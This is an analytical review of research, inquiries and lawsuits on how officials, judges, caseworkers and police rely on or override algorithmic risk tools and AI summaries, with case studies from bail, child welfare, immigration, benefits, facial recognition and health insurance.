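The case for showing judges the tool's advice is stronger the more weight someone gives to the harm of cash bail itself, because the advice made judges more lenient. If that harm is given less weight, the comparison can be ambiguous or favour judges who decide alone. The trial of the tool can establish how the advice affected decisions, but a legislature or court still has to decide which mistakes it most wants to avoid.

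### What judges say about the tools

Some researchers have watched or questioned people in court instead of analysing files. Albright cites ethnographic studies by Christin (2017) and Pruss (2023), which found a "decoupling" between how courts are supposed to use algorithms and how they actually do. RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* similarly reports that judges frequently ignore the recommendations, and concludes that the tools have therefore done little to reduce money bail and detention.

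Interviews can reveal why judges ignore a tool, but they are a poor guide to how much it influences them. Utah judges who saw advice to release a defendant disregarded it 72% of the time, so a judge there could truthfully say that she usually did so. But seeing the advice changed the result for about one in thirteen of those defendants.

Judges can also be wrong about what they rely on. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 1975 study by Ebbesen and Konecni, in which judges claimed to consider many factors when setting bail but seemed to follow the prosecutor's recommendation almost exclusively. A judge who ignores the software may therefore be deferring to someone else rather than assessing the defendant independently.

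### Whether judges catch the tool's errors

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have had at most modest effects on judges and that the evidence doesn't suggest over-reliance. They point out that judges often override the tools, that the tool used in Dane County had no effect on accuracy, and that the tool's influence declined in Virginia. They hope this will calm fears of automation bias among lawyers.

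Their review doesn't cite Albright's study, which is the clearest evidence of a larger effect. But part of the disagreement is about units. On a base of 32%, an increase of 30–40% is 10–13 percentage points, and defendants near the high-risk cut-off probably started from a lower base. The rise from 20% to 28% in Utah is also an increase of nearly 40%. These changes affect whether defendants have to find money to get out of jail, and they tend to seem modest in percentage points but large in relative terms.

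The review also describes a meta-analysis by Viljoen and colleagues (2019) as finding small reductions in incarceration. The odds ratio was 0.63, which would lower an incarceration rate of 50% to about 39%. The quality of the evidence is a better reason to discount the result than the size of the effect, because more than half of the 22 studies had a serious risk of bias.

Albright's study shows that recommendations influence judges, but not that judges accept bad ones. Judges who released more people on the legislature's advice may have been right to do so, and they still rejected that advice in many cases. Her result therefore doesn't refute the review on over-reliance.

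But the evidence in the review doesn't show that judges catch errors either. Judges can override a tool often and still have a high over-reliance rate if they reject its correct recommendations and follow its incorrect ones, and Angelova and colleagues found that most judges chose their overrides badly. The Dane County trial found no change in accuracy across all decisions together, which could also happen if the advice corrected some of a commissioner's mistakes and caused an equal number of new ones. Calculating an over-reliance rate requires knowing which recommendations were wrong, and nobody knows that for defendants whom a judge detains on the tool's advice.

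Researchers can use clerical errors to test whether judges follow wrong recommendations, because a recommendation based on a miscalculation is wrong by the tool's own rules, whatever the defendant later does. Albright describes a study by Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012), who used calculation mistakes in sentencing guidelines, an older form of advice to judges. Mistakenly high or low recommendations changed the sentences that judges imposed. If judges had reliably checked the calculations, the mistakes would have had no effect.

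Dyevre and Shahvaroughi list this study among the evidence that judges are prone to anchoring, but don't consider it when they discuss over-reliance. It deserves more attention there because it is the closest this research comes to a laboratory experiment with planted errors, and the judges didn't reliably catch the errors in the calculations. However, people made these calculations by hand, and guidelines may carry more authority than a risk score.

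Courts could repeat the test with risk tools. In Kentucky, wrongly recording a pending case would have added 7 points to a defendant's score, enough to move someone from the middle of the moderate band to high risk. An audit could find such mistakes in old files and compare the affected defendants with correctly scored defendants who had the same true score. If judges treated the two groups alike, that would be good evidence that they relied on the file rather than the risk label.

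## Evidence from child protection, welfare and immigration agencies

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, created something close to the test proposed for Kentucky. The county's child-protection hotline introduced a risk tool in August 2016, and the fault caused staff to see some wrong scores. Researchers later had both the scores staff saw and the scores they should have seen, so they could compare how staff treated correct and incorrect scores in real cases.

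### The fault in Allegheny County

Hotline workers decide whether a report of child abuse or neglect should lead to an investigation. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool gives them a score from 1 to 20. One of its two models predicts whether the authorities will place a child outside the home, and the other predicts whether someone will report the child again. Workers see the highest score that either model gives any child in the report. If a child scores 18 or more for placement, they also see a "mandatory" flag, but they can still decide against an investigation if a supervisor approves.

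The tool's main fault was that its database queries sometimes wrongly returned zeros, so a family with three earlier investigations could appear to have none. Most scores were still right or nearly right, and workers could look up the correct records themselves.

In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova used the fault to test whether workers followed wrong scores. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of the cases that should have scored higher and only about 30% of the others. If they had followed the scores blindly, the two rates would have been the same. More than half of the underestimated cases then led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others.

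This is good evidence that workers avoided omission errors, but they may not have noticed that the scores were wrong. A worker who listens to the call, reads the family's records and gives the score little weight will correct many errors without knowing it. The child is just as safe as if the worker had noticed, but the worker won't report the fault to the agency. De-Arteaga and her colleagues suggest that workers might have noticed the fault if the tool had displayed the facts behind each score, but that they might equally have trusted the display and stopped checking the original records.

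A 2022 follow-up, also titled *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, addresses a weakness in the comparison. The scoring errors were partly predictable from other facts about a case, so underestimated cases may have been more dangerous than correctly scored cases with the same true score. The follow-up adjusts for the type of allegation, the individual worker and the month, and still finds that workers investigated underestimated cases more often. It also confirms that those investigations led to services or a reopened case more often. However, a different official decides whether to provide services or reopen a case, and does so only for families who were investigated.

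### Errors that needed a supervisor's approval

The evidence on commission errors, in which people follow a wrong recommendation, is less reassuring. Workers investigated 66% of all cases that carried the mandatory flag and 57% of those that carried it by mistake. De-Arteaga and her colleagues emphasize the difference, which suggests that workers resisted some of the wrong flags. But workers still followed 57% of the wrong flags, and this is one of the few over-reliance rates from real decisions. The flags were judged wrong only by the tool's own rules, and some of these families may have needed an investigation for other reasons.

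The follow-up found only 41 cases with a mistaken flag. The odds of an investigation were about 2.4 times as high for these cases as for comparable cases without a flag, and the investigations less often led to services or a reopened case. The authors call the higher odds of investigation a hint of automation bias, with a *p*-value of 0.02 that missed their stricter threshold of 0.01.

The supervisor rule may explain why workers seem to have been better at correcting mistakenly low scores than mistaken flags. Workers could order an investigation despite a low score, but they had to persuade a supervisor before overriding a flag. Either the extra effort or fear of blame could produce this result, and 41 cases are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

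Many of the workers had learned to assess reports before the tool existed, so data that end in December 2017 can't test Bainbridge's argument that skills deteriorate when people don't use them.

### Racial disparities at the hotline

Researchers have also asked whether workers made the tool's racial disparities better or worse. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, repeated an earlier study after the county sent them corrected data. Their results are similar to those of the follow-up by De-Arteaga's group:

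| Share investigated | Black children | White or other children | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ***A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, follow-up** | | | |
| Workers before the tool | 68% | 59% | 9 |
| Workers with the tool | 62% | 53% | 9 |
| Tool alone (simulated) | 66% | 51% | 15 |
| **Stapleton and colleagues** | | | |
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
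| Tool alone (simulated) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

(The follow-up counts reports and compares those involving a Black child with all others. Stapleton and colleagues count individual children and compare Black with white.)

Workers using the tool produced a smaller gap than the tool would have produced alone. The 17.9 points probably overstate the difference, because that simulation assumes that every child the tool rated high risk (58% of the total) is investigated, and workers investigated fewer children than that. In the follow-up, which keeps the number of investigations the same, the gap is still larger for the tool, at 15 points compared with 9 for the workers.

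But the county never let the tool decide alone. Workers can fairly be credited with preventing it from widening the racial disparity in investigations, though Black families were still investigated disproportionately, to about the same degree as before the tool was introduced.

The follow-up also found that, among reports with the same score and type of allegation, the odds of an investigation were about 1.5 times as high when a Black child was involved. This is compatible with the smaller overall gap, because Black children had higher scores on average, and workers who followed the scores only loosely passed on less of that difference, even though they added a disparity of their own. Details from callers may justify some of that added disparity, since the data record only the type of allegation. The study found no clear sign of selective adherence, because workers responded to a higher score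 in much the same way for both groups.

The corrected data also reversed the result on accuracy. In the original study, the tool alone was more accurate than workers using it (51.0% to 46.5%). In the new analysis, workers using the tool were more accurate (50.4% to 48.4%). Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw any conclusion about which is more accurate. The reversal came from corrections that included which cases to exclude and how to identify each child, so small differences in accuracy calculated from agency records deserve little confidence.

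### What caseworkers are trying to decide

Even perfect records wouldn't settle the question of accuracy, because the tool predicts different outcomes from the ones caseworkers are concerned with. In qualitative research for the original Allegheny study, workers disagreed with the tool's designers about which outcomes mattered. Stapleton and colleagues compare judging workers by the tool's targets to scoring a player at a game "they are not actually playing". A worker may want to know whether a child is in immediate danger, while the tool predicts whether the authorities will later remove the child. An investigation can also lead to a removal, so the agency's own response affects whether the prediction comes true.

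A family's record also reflects the agency's past behaviour. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), which examines how caseworkers make decisions, cites research arguing that families in the system experience excessive surveillance and arbitrary decisions, and that tools such as Allegheny's absorb these patterns. If two families are equally safe but neighbours and teachers have reported one of them four times, that family will probably have the higher score. A caseworker who knows that the earlier reports were not substantiated has a good reason to discount the score.

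The problem could affect many agencies. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* cites a 2021 American Civil Liberties Union survey, which found that 26 US states had considered using predictive analytics in child welfare.

### A randomized trial in Colorado

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a trial that measured harm to children, so it did not have to judge workers by their agreement with the tool. The trial ran in a large Colorado county between November 2020 and March 2022 and covered 4,681 children. For a random half of families, the teams deciding whether to investigate could see a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether the agency would place a child in foster care within two years.

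Teams of about five people met each weekday morning. One member read out the new allegation before anyone looked up the score. The model used the family's history but not the allegation, so the team always had important information that the score did not reflect. Managers had trained staff not to decide on the score alone. State law requires an investigation after a clear allegation of sexual abuse, for example, even if the family has no history and a low score. The team had to decide unanimously.

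Grimon and Mills obtained hospital records for the whole state and combined six kinds of visit associated with maltreatment into an index of harm. With the tool, the index fell by 0.05 standard deviations (*p* = 0.046). Hospital admissions for injuries fell by 21%, from about 0.17 to 0.13 per child (*p* = 0.068). The share of children with the most extreme harm scores fell from 1.5% to 0.6%, which is about 20 children.

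These results are encouraging but fragile. Grimon and Mills had chosen the six kinds of visit in advance, but not the way of combining them, and a simple count of the visits gives a weaker result (*p* = 0.100). They hadn't planned the analysis of extreme cases either. But chance is a less likely explanation because all six kinds of visit became less common, and children for whom the score was temporarily unavailable did about as well as those in the group without the tool.

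The workers achieved this without following the scores, and seem instead to have chosen better among children with similar scores. They didn't investigate more families overall or investigate high-scoring children more often than before. Investigators found injuries on 11% of the children teams selected with the tool and 6% of those selected without it. Children the teams decided not to investigate also later had fewer hospital visits of the kinds in the index when teams had used the tool, although this difference is only marginally significant.

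The teams' notes may help explain how the score could improve decisions even though nobody acted on it directly. With the tool, teams were more likely to mention siblings and custody and to use words such as "prior", "new" and "immediate". These changes in wording were small, at about four percentage points, but Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved teams from searching through old records and left them more attention for what had changed in the family. The benefits were almost entirely in complicated cases, such as those where the notes recorded uncertainty.

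Workers in Allegheny similarly investigated more of the cases that qualified for a mandatory flag after the tool was introduced, and they did so equally often when the fault had hidden the flag. The displayed scores in those cases were mostly still high, which may be enough to explain why workers investigated them as often. But workers may also have learned from the tool to pay more attention to a family's history.

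The Colorado trial provides less evidence about race, because it included only 170 Black children and some comparisons rest on groups as small as 23. Without the tool, teams were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children with below-average scores than other children with similar scores. With the tool, the difference almost disappeared. A change this large in such small groups needs to be replicated before an agency relies on it. Grimon and Mills also estimate that the tool roughly halved differences in harm between demographic groups, but the estimate isn't statistically significant. Earlier versions of their paper reported a highly significant result, which they now attribute to an error in how they used a statistics program.

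Grimon and Mills conclude that workers using the tool did better than either workers or the tool would have done alone. The trial supports the comparison with workers alone. The comparison with the tool alone is a simulation, because state law did not allow the tool to decide cases by itself. The simulation used assumptions that favoured the tool, and the teams of workers using it still did slightly better, though the difference was not statistically significant. Even a tie would be better than the average result in the laboratory experiments pooled by Vaccaro and colleagues, where people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. This may be because Colorado's teams had heard the allegation, which the tool did not take into account.

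### When US immigration authorities stopped recommending release

Officers of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) use software called the Risk Classification Assessment when deciding whether to detain people during immigration proceedings. The software assesses flight risk and danger to the public. It could originally recommend detention or release, or refer the case to a supervisor. On 5 June 2017, ICE removed the option to recommend release.

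In *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, Hausman (2025) compared decisions made shortly before and after that date. Releases, including releases on bond, fell from about 10% of decisions to about 5%. The software then recommended detention in more than nine cases out of ten. Officers overrode those recommendations only slightly more often than before, and supervisors became more likely to overrule them when they did.

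The sudden drop is strong evidence that the change on 5 June led to more detention. It is much harder to say which part of the change was responsible:

- ICE also cut referrals to supervisors by two-thirds, so many cases that would previously have gone to a supervisor now came with a recommendation to detain.
- The calculation of flight risk changed too. Hausman says he can't separate the effect of the new risk scores from that of the new recommendations.
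- Officers may have understood the new software as an instruction from management. They would then have been obeying their employer, and a memo might have had the same effect.

Political pressure is another possible cause. *Disappearance of Discretionary Detention*, a study of ICE records from the New York City area, alleges that officers manipulated the tool to detain low-risk immigrants across the board. *The Human Factor* links officers' use of the software to enforcement priorities and their own political preferences. A gradual hardening of attitudes could explain why so few officers resisted once the release recommendation was gone, but it wouldn't explain why releases fell so abruptly in June.

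Before the change, officers overrode well over half of the software's recommendations to release someone, but almost none of its recommendations to detain. Automation bias alone would have led them to follow both. The difference is what we would expect if officers already preferred detention, or expected more blame for a mistaken release. The release recommendation still seems to have influenced some of them, perhaps because it reduced the blame they would face if a release went wrong, as Albright suggests for Kentucky's judges.

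ICE officers almost never overrode a recommendation to detain, and Hausman knows of no court where judges did the same. In Virginia, he notes, judges overrode 57% of the sentencing tool's recommendations for diversion and 27% of those against it. He suggests that ICE officers may differ because they lack a judge's independence.

When the news site Vice asked about the change, an ICE spokesman said that "final custody decisions are always made by ICE deportation officers" (*ICE Modified Its Risk Assessment Software So It Automatically Recommends Detention*, Vice). This statement can be formally true of every case in Hausman's data, including those where a supervisor reversed an officer's decision to release someone.

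### What a very low override rate can prove

An agreement rate says little by itself, but an extremely low override rate does limit how many errors staff can have corrected. Let *o* be the share of recommendations that staff override and *e* the share that are wrong. Even if every override corrects an error, staff catch at most *o*/*e* of the errors. When *e* is larger than *o*, the over-reliance rate is therefore at least

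1 − *o*/*e*

Suppose that staff override 5 of 1,000 recommendations, or 0.5%:

| Share of recommendations that are wrong | Wrong recommendations | Most that staff can have corrected | Lowest possible over-reliance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5 | 5 | 0% |
| 1% | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| 5% | 50 | 5 | 90% |
| 20% | 200 | 5 | 97.5% |

If an agency's staff override the tool this rarely, either the tool is almost never wrong or the staff miss most of its errors. Finding out which is true requires an independent estimate of the tool's errors.

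A low override rate also doesn't prove that staff deferred to the tool, since they may have studied each file and reached the same conclusion. A before-and-after comparison is better evidence about independence than any single override rate, and the ICE data allow one because the recommendations changed suddenly while the people arriving presumably did not. If officers had been judging each case independently, they would have overridden the new recommendations much more often, and releases would have stayed at about 10%. Instead, overrides rose only slightly and releases halved.

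The period a rate covers also matters, because a rate that combines months before and after a software change would hide how staff responded to the change.

An override rate also depends on which recommendations are included in the denominator. In a hypothetical office, staff override 2 of 900 recommendations to detain and 60 of 100 recommendations to release. People wrongly marked for detention have almost no chance of a correction, while most of those marked for release are detained anyway. The overall override rate of 6.2% hides this difference and might suggest a modest but healthy amount of independent judgement. Agencies should publish separate rates for recommendations that help a person and those that harm them. They should also state whether an override counts if a supervisor later cancels it, since otherwise an officer's failed attempt to release someone could count as evidence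 of effective oversight.

### AI summaries of asylum interviews

Officials in Britain's Home Office rely on transcripts of asylum interviews when deciding whether someone needs protection, and the department has tested software that summarises them. The software makes no recommendation that an official could reject, so it has no override rate. If a summary omits the reason a claimant fled, the official may never learn that it is missing.

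The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers both this tool, called Asylum Case Summarisation, and Asylum Policy Search, an assistant that finds and summarises official information about conditions in other countries. The department ran small pilots between May and December 2024. In *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament, Home Office minister Norris (2026) reported that officials who had the interview summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster on average than a comparison group.

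Technical specialists checked every summary before officials could use it. They removed 9% because of inaccurate or missing information, according to another government written answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*. Of the officials who used the remaining summaries, 23% said they weren't fully confident in them.

Removing bad summaries protected the claimants, but it means the pilot can't show whether officials would have noticed the errors. The time saving was also measured on summaries that somebody else had already checked. If the Home Office used the tool without specialists checking the summaries, about 90 of every 1,000 claims would come with a faulty one, assuming the same error rate. Officials would have to find the errors themselves by reading the transcript, which would reduce the time saved.

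The doubts that officials expressed don't fill this gap, because people's opinions of a tool are a poor guide to how they use it.

Reports conflict about how widely officials use the tools. The campaign organisation Open Rights Group says in *Automating the hostile environment* that the policy search is available to all asylum decision-makers. In January 2026 its campaigner Sara Alsherif wrote that the Home Office would introduce the interview summaries that month (Alsherif, *Saving time, risking lives*). But in its undated answer about error rates, the government said the department had not yet introduced the summaries in ordinary casework, and in March 2026 Norris still described both tools as having been piloted. Norris's answer is the better guide to the position in March 2026 because it is more recent than Alsherif's article and comes from the department itself.

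Open Rights Group's *AI in Asylum Decisions* (June 2026) called for an independent investigation by the immigration inspectorate, remedies for affected applicants, and guidance for caseworkers before any further use. A legal opinion reported by EIN, an immigration-law information service, notes that both tools "create new text for the Decision-Maker to consider". An official who checks a summary must compare the paraphrase with the transcript, whereas a search engine that only pointed to the relevant page would leave the official to read the claimant's own words.

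The Home Office already has the material to test how many errors in summaries its officials overlook. It could ask officials to make mock decisions on closed claims, including some whose summaries its specialists rejected. Some officials would see only the transcript, while others would also see the summary but not be told whether it was faulty. The department could then count the facts that officials with a faulty summary missed and the others found, without putting any claimant at risk.

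## Inquiries, lawsuits and press investigations

Agency records can show how often officials followed a tool's recommendations, but they seldom show what a particular official saw on the screen, how long she had to decide, or what her manager expected of her. Inquiries, lawsuits and press investigations sometimes uncover these details, usually after a decision has gone badly wrong. Some of the accounts below rest on official findings, which deserve more trust than the complaints behind the others, because no court has yet tested those complaints.

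### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents can claim back much of the cost of childcare from the tax authority. From 2013 the authority scored these claims with a "risk classification model", which estimated how likely each was to be incorrect. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), officials then reviewed the highest-scoring claims by hand, but the system gave them no reasons for the scores.

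She therefore knew that a claim was suspicious but not why. The score might have been high because of an implausible number of childcare hours or because of the parent's nationality, which was one of the model's risk factors. An official who saw that nationality had raised the score could have discounted it. Without that information, the obvious response was to keep asking the family for documents until something was missing.

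The tax authority also kept secret blacklists for two decades that mixed credible and unsubstantiated signs of fraud. Against Child Trafficking's *Dutch scandal serves as a warning for Europe*, a repost of a Politico article, reports that being on the blacklist led to a higher risk score. An official who saw that a parent was blacklisted and had a high score could easily have taken these for two separate warnings, although the blacklisting had helped to raise the score.

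In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that the tax authority's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory, and later fined it €2.75 million. In 2022 the government admitted to institutional racism at the tax authority.

It is harder to say how much of the harm came from officials trusting the model. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) says that tens of thousands of parents were falsely accused of fraud as a result of the system. The official findings also point to other causes. In 2017 the National Ombudsman described how the authority had stopped the benefits of 232 families because they used a childminding agency that investigators had singled out as suspect.

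In *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020), the parliamentary committee that investigated the scandal also blamed an all-or-nothing rule for repayments. Suppose a parent received €10,000 in benefits and had to pay €2,000 of the childcare bill herself. If she could prove paying only €1,800, she might have to return the entire €10,000. Even an official who reviewed her file carefully could therefore have ruined the family financially over a real shortfall of €200. The country's highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019.

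The Politico article describes Chermaine Leysner, a student with three small children, who received a demand for more than €100,000 in 2012, before the model was in use. According to the article, it is unclear why she was targeted. Over-reliance on a score may explain why officials investigated many of the families, but not why the bills were so large or why families who protested had no success for years.

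### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme was a different kind of failure from the Dutch scandal, though the two are often mentioned together. Between 2015 and 2019 the government used Robodebt to claim back welfare payments from people who had supposedly under-reported their earnings. The software compared the earnings people had reported to the welfare agency each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. When the two didn't match and the person didn't supply payslips, it divided the annual income evenly over the year.

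A person could earn A$26,000 in the first half of a year, lose her job, and then truthfully report no income while on benefits. The software would spread her earnings over 26 fortnights, at A$1,000 each. It would then count A$1,000 as unreported income for every fortnight she was out of work, and calculate a debt.

Before Robodebt, staff checked discrepancies in welfare recipients' income and could ask employers for records. An official with a recipient's payslips could quickly spot a mistake. The main version of the scheme, launched in 2016, moved that work to the recipients, many of whom no longer had payslips from years earlier. If they didn't respond, the scheme usually issued the debt without human review. Those cases did not involve over-reliance on the software's advice, because no official received any.

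Colleen Taylor, an experienced compliance officer, was among the staff who noticed that the debts were wrong. She wrote to warn the head of the department in early 2017, and later told the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme that little had come of her warning. In the same year Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled that averaging could not prove a debt. The department continued the scheme and didn't appeal, which kept the question from reaching a higher court.

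The Australian government stopped defending the legality of its Robodebt scheme in November 2019, when it conceded a test case brought by Deanna Amato. By then it had raised more than A$1.7 billion in invalid debts against about 433,000 people. The Royal Commission's *Report* (2023) called the scheme "neither fair nor legal" and found that lawyers in the social services department had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that income averaging didn't fit the legislation.

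Later versions put staff back into some of the steps but kept the averaging. Those staff would have had no more success than Taylor unless they also had the power to refuse a debt calculated by averaging. In the terms Sterz and colleagues use for effective oversight, Taylor had the knowledge and the right intentions but lacked causal power.

### Arrests after facial-recognition matches

American detectives who use facial recognition have far more power over the outcome than the staff who worked on Robodebt did, and usually more time. A detective uploads a picture of a suspect, and the software searches a collection of photographs and returns the most similar faces. Vendors and police forces generally advise that the result is only a lead.

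A large collection makes false leads almost inevitable. The expected number of innocent people who resemble the suspect closely enough to count as a match is

*N* × *f*

where *N* is the number of people searched and *f* is the share of strangers whom the software wrongly matches. If *f* is one in a million and *N* is 30 million, the search finds about 30 innocent people. If the offender isn't in the collection, every match is wrong.

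Checking a facial recognition match by eye is of limited use. The software chose the photograph because it looks like the suspect, so a detective who compares the two faces will naturally see a likeness. In experiments, people also accept a weaker likeness once they know that a person or a machine has declared a match. A witness has the same difficulty. Robert Williams, whom Detroit police wrongly arrested in 2020, said in his lawsuit that the security contractor who picked him from a set of photographs had seen the thief only on video. Better evidence has to come from something other than the face, such as where the matched person was on the day of the crime.

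The recent lawsuits mostly allege that police skipped this step. Angela Lipps of Tennessee spent more than five months in jail in 2025 over bank thefts in North Dakota. Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* summarises her complaint, which says she had never been to North Dakota and lived about 1,200 miles away. Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother*, which relays a Fox News report, adds that the thief in the surveillance footage lacked Lipps's neck tattoo. Police had allegedly searched with the photograph from a fake identity card instead of the footage. If so, even a correct match would have identified only the person pictured on the card, who may not have been the person in the bank.

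The police department in neighbouring West Fargo had the same match in the same investigation and, according to the complaint, declined to seek charges because nothing corroborated it. Fargo police allegedly presented the match as an identification rather than a lead, so the software can't be the whole explanation. Fargo's police and city government acknowledged investigative errors at a press conference in March 2026. *Facial Recognition False Arrest* (2026), published by CaraComp, which sells face-recognition software, reports that the police deny wrongdoing.

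Robert Dillon's complaint describes something closer to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. A Florida search system listed him as a possible match for a man who had tried to lure a child at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach in November 2023. Dillon lived more than 300 miles away, and the suspect was supposedly a regular customer, which should have cast doubt on the match at once. According to Common Dreams' *Florida Man's Wrongful Arrest Suit Highlights Dangers of AI Facial Recognition*, the complaint alleges that the detective left evidence in Dillon's favour out of the warrant request. A judge's approval is a second human check, but it does little good if the judge sees only the evidence that fits the match.

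Police arrested Dillon in August 2024, about eight months after the search, so haste is unlikely to explain the arrest. Prosecutors later dropped the charges. One of the sheriff's offices he is suing declined to comment on the lawsuit.

The clearest example of automation bias comes from Reno, Nevada, because the officer had evidence that the match was wrong. In September 2023 a casino's facial recognition system matched Jason Killinger to a man the casino had banned for falling asleep there. Killinger was carrying several identity documents, including a driver's licence with his photograph and a different name from the banned man's. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police* recounts that the officer, a recruit named Richard Jager, phoned his sergeant, who told him to arrest Killinger and check his fingerprints. Jager suspected that the licence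 came from a conspiracy with somebody at the motor vehicle department.

In January 2026 Jager testified that the arrest should never have happened. He took full responsibility, though he had asked for help and followed the advice he got. His department had no policy on the technology, and city filings described the casino's software as "so reliable" that officers asked the casino to identify suspects for them. A new officer who trusted the licence over the software's match would have had to disagree with the casino and his own sergeant.

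A written policy doesn't guarantee that police will corroborate a face recognition match. The police in Florence, Kentucky, had a rule that a match is only a lead, yet a detective there allegedly relied on nothing else when he had Alain Vizcay Osorio arrested for cheque fraud in 2024. Osorio showed that he hadn't been at the bank, and prosecutors dropped the case. In November 2026 a federal judge let his lawsuit proceed. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), the judge wrote that the constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". At this stage a court assumes the plaintiff's account is true, so the ruling doesn't establish what the detective did.

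### Denials by US health insurers

Doctors at the insurer Cigna had full authority to overrule its claims software but, according to ProPublica, almost no time to do so. ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023) described a system called PxDx, which compares the code for a test or procedure with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna will pay. If the two don't match, the system sends the claim to a company doctor to reject. Doctors could sign off on these rejections in batches without opening the patients' files.

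Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Nobody can read a file that quickly. The company had organised the work so that doctors didn't need to form an opinion, so psychological theories about attention or anchoring explain little here.

Cigna replied that PxDx is a simple sorting tool that doesn't use AI and that it speeds up payments to doctors. The company also said that the review takes place after treatment and so doesn't deny anybody care. Patients have indeed already been treated by then, but they may have to pay for the treatment themselves. The list of codes may be right for nearly all patients, but the doctor who signs off is supposed to catch the unusual ones for whom it is wrong. One of them, Nick van Terheyden, got a bill of about $350 for a vitamin D test and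 had to go to an outside reviewer to get the decision reversed.

The case against UnitedHealth concerns care that patients were still receiving. Its subsidiary naviHealth used a tool called nH Predict to estimate how many days an older patient would need in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital. Ross and Herman (2023) reported in STAT's *UnitedHealth pushed employees to follow an algorithm to cut off Medicare patients' rehab care* that managers told staff to keep patients' stays within 3% of the predicted length, and later within 1%.

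On a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If the target applied to an employee's average, she could keep one patient for an extra day only by sending others home early. She could know that a prediction was wrong for a particular patient and still follow it. In an experiment on bail predictions, paying people to agree with a program also made them agree more, even though they stood to gain only a few pence, while the employee's job was at stake.

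UnitedHealth says the tool guides conversations about what care a patient may need and doesn't decide coverage, which depends on the government's criteria and the patient's insurance terms. The family of Gene Lokken disputes this in a class action. Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. After the insurer stopped paying, the family spent about $150,000 on his care until he died in 2023.

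The complaint claims that nH Predict has a 90% error rate, because about 90% of patients' appeals against denials succeed. It also says that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. Out of 10,000 denials, that would mean 20 appeals and 18 reversals, with no information about whether the other 9,980 denials were correct. People presumably appeal when they have a strong case, so the true error rate is probably lower than 90%, but it can't be estimated from these figures. The reversals do show that the company's own reviewers had failed to catch clear mistakes.

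A US Senate subcommittee's report, *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), found that UnitedHealthcare refused 10.9% of requests for post-acute care in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022. The company automated more of its process over this period, but other rules changed too, so the figures can't show how much of the increase came from staff deferring to a prediction.

In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth but allowed two to continue, both about whether the company broke its contract with patients. Its insurance documents had said that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. In March 2025 a judge in California allowed part of a similar lawsuit against Cigna to continue. Neither ruling settled how the companies had used their software.

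### The Home Office's enforcement tool

In Britain, campaigners have obtained the instructions that tell officials how to respond to the software's suggestions, which are missing from most of these cases. The Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to suggest the next step against people who may have no right to stay. It follows fixed rules written by staff and doesn't learn from data. Eastern Eye (2024), citing the Guardian, reported that the tool covered about 41,000 people facing removal action.

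Privacy International's *Submissions to the Information Commissioner's Office* (2025), a complaint to the data protection regulator, reconstructs the process from training manuals. A manager sets up a group for one kind of action, such as preparing people for removal, and assigns caseworkers to it. For each recommendation in that group, the caseworker sees tabs on the person's documents, family, vulnerability, "harm" and barriers to removal. According to the manual, she should also consult the main case records. She then accepts the recommendation, rejects it or puts it on hold.

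Her options aren't equally easy:

| | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | None needed | Must choose one from a menu |
| Other records | Must enter the action for it to happen, according to the Home Office | Must update them so that the tool doesn't recommend the person again |
| Time to change her mind | 5 days | 20 days |

(The time limits are those for preparing removals. Other uses of the tool have different ones.)

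Privacy International's *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government* calls these features "design nudges" towards acceptance. The time limits give a caseworker four times as long to turn a rejection into an acceptance as to do the reverse. The reason may be innocent, since an accepted case has to move on to the next team at some point. Rejecting may also take less extra effort than the campaigners suggest, because picking a reason from a menu takes seconds and, if the Home Office is right, an acceptance also creates work in another system.

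The requirement to give a reason matters more, because managers can look up why a caseworker rejected any recommendation, but caseworkers leave no explanation when they wrongly accept one. According to the manual, the reasons help the department find faults in its rules and data. However, they can reveal only faults that caseworkers have already caught.

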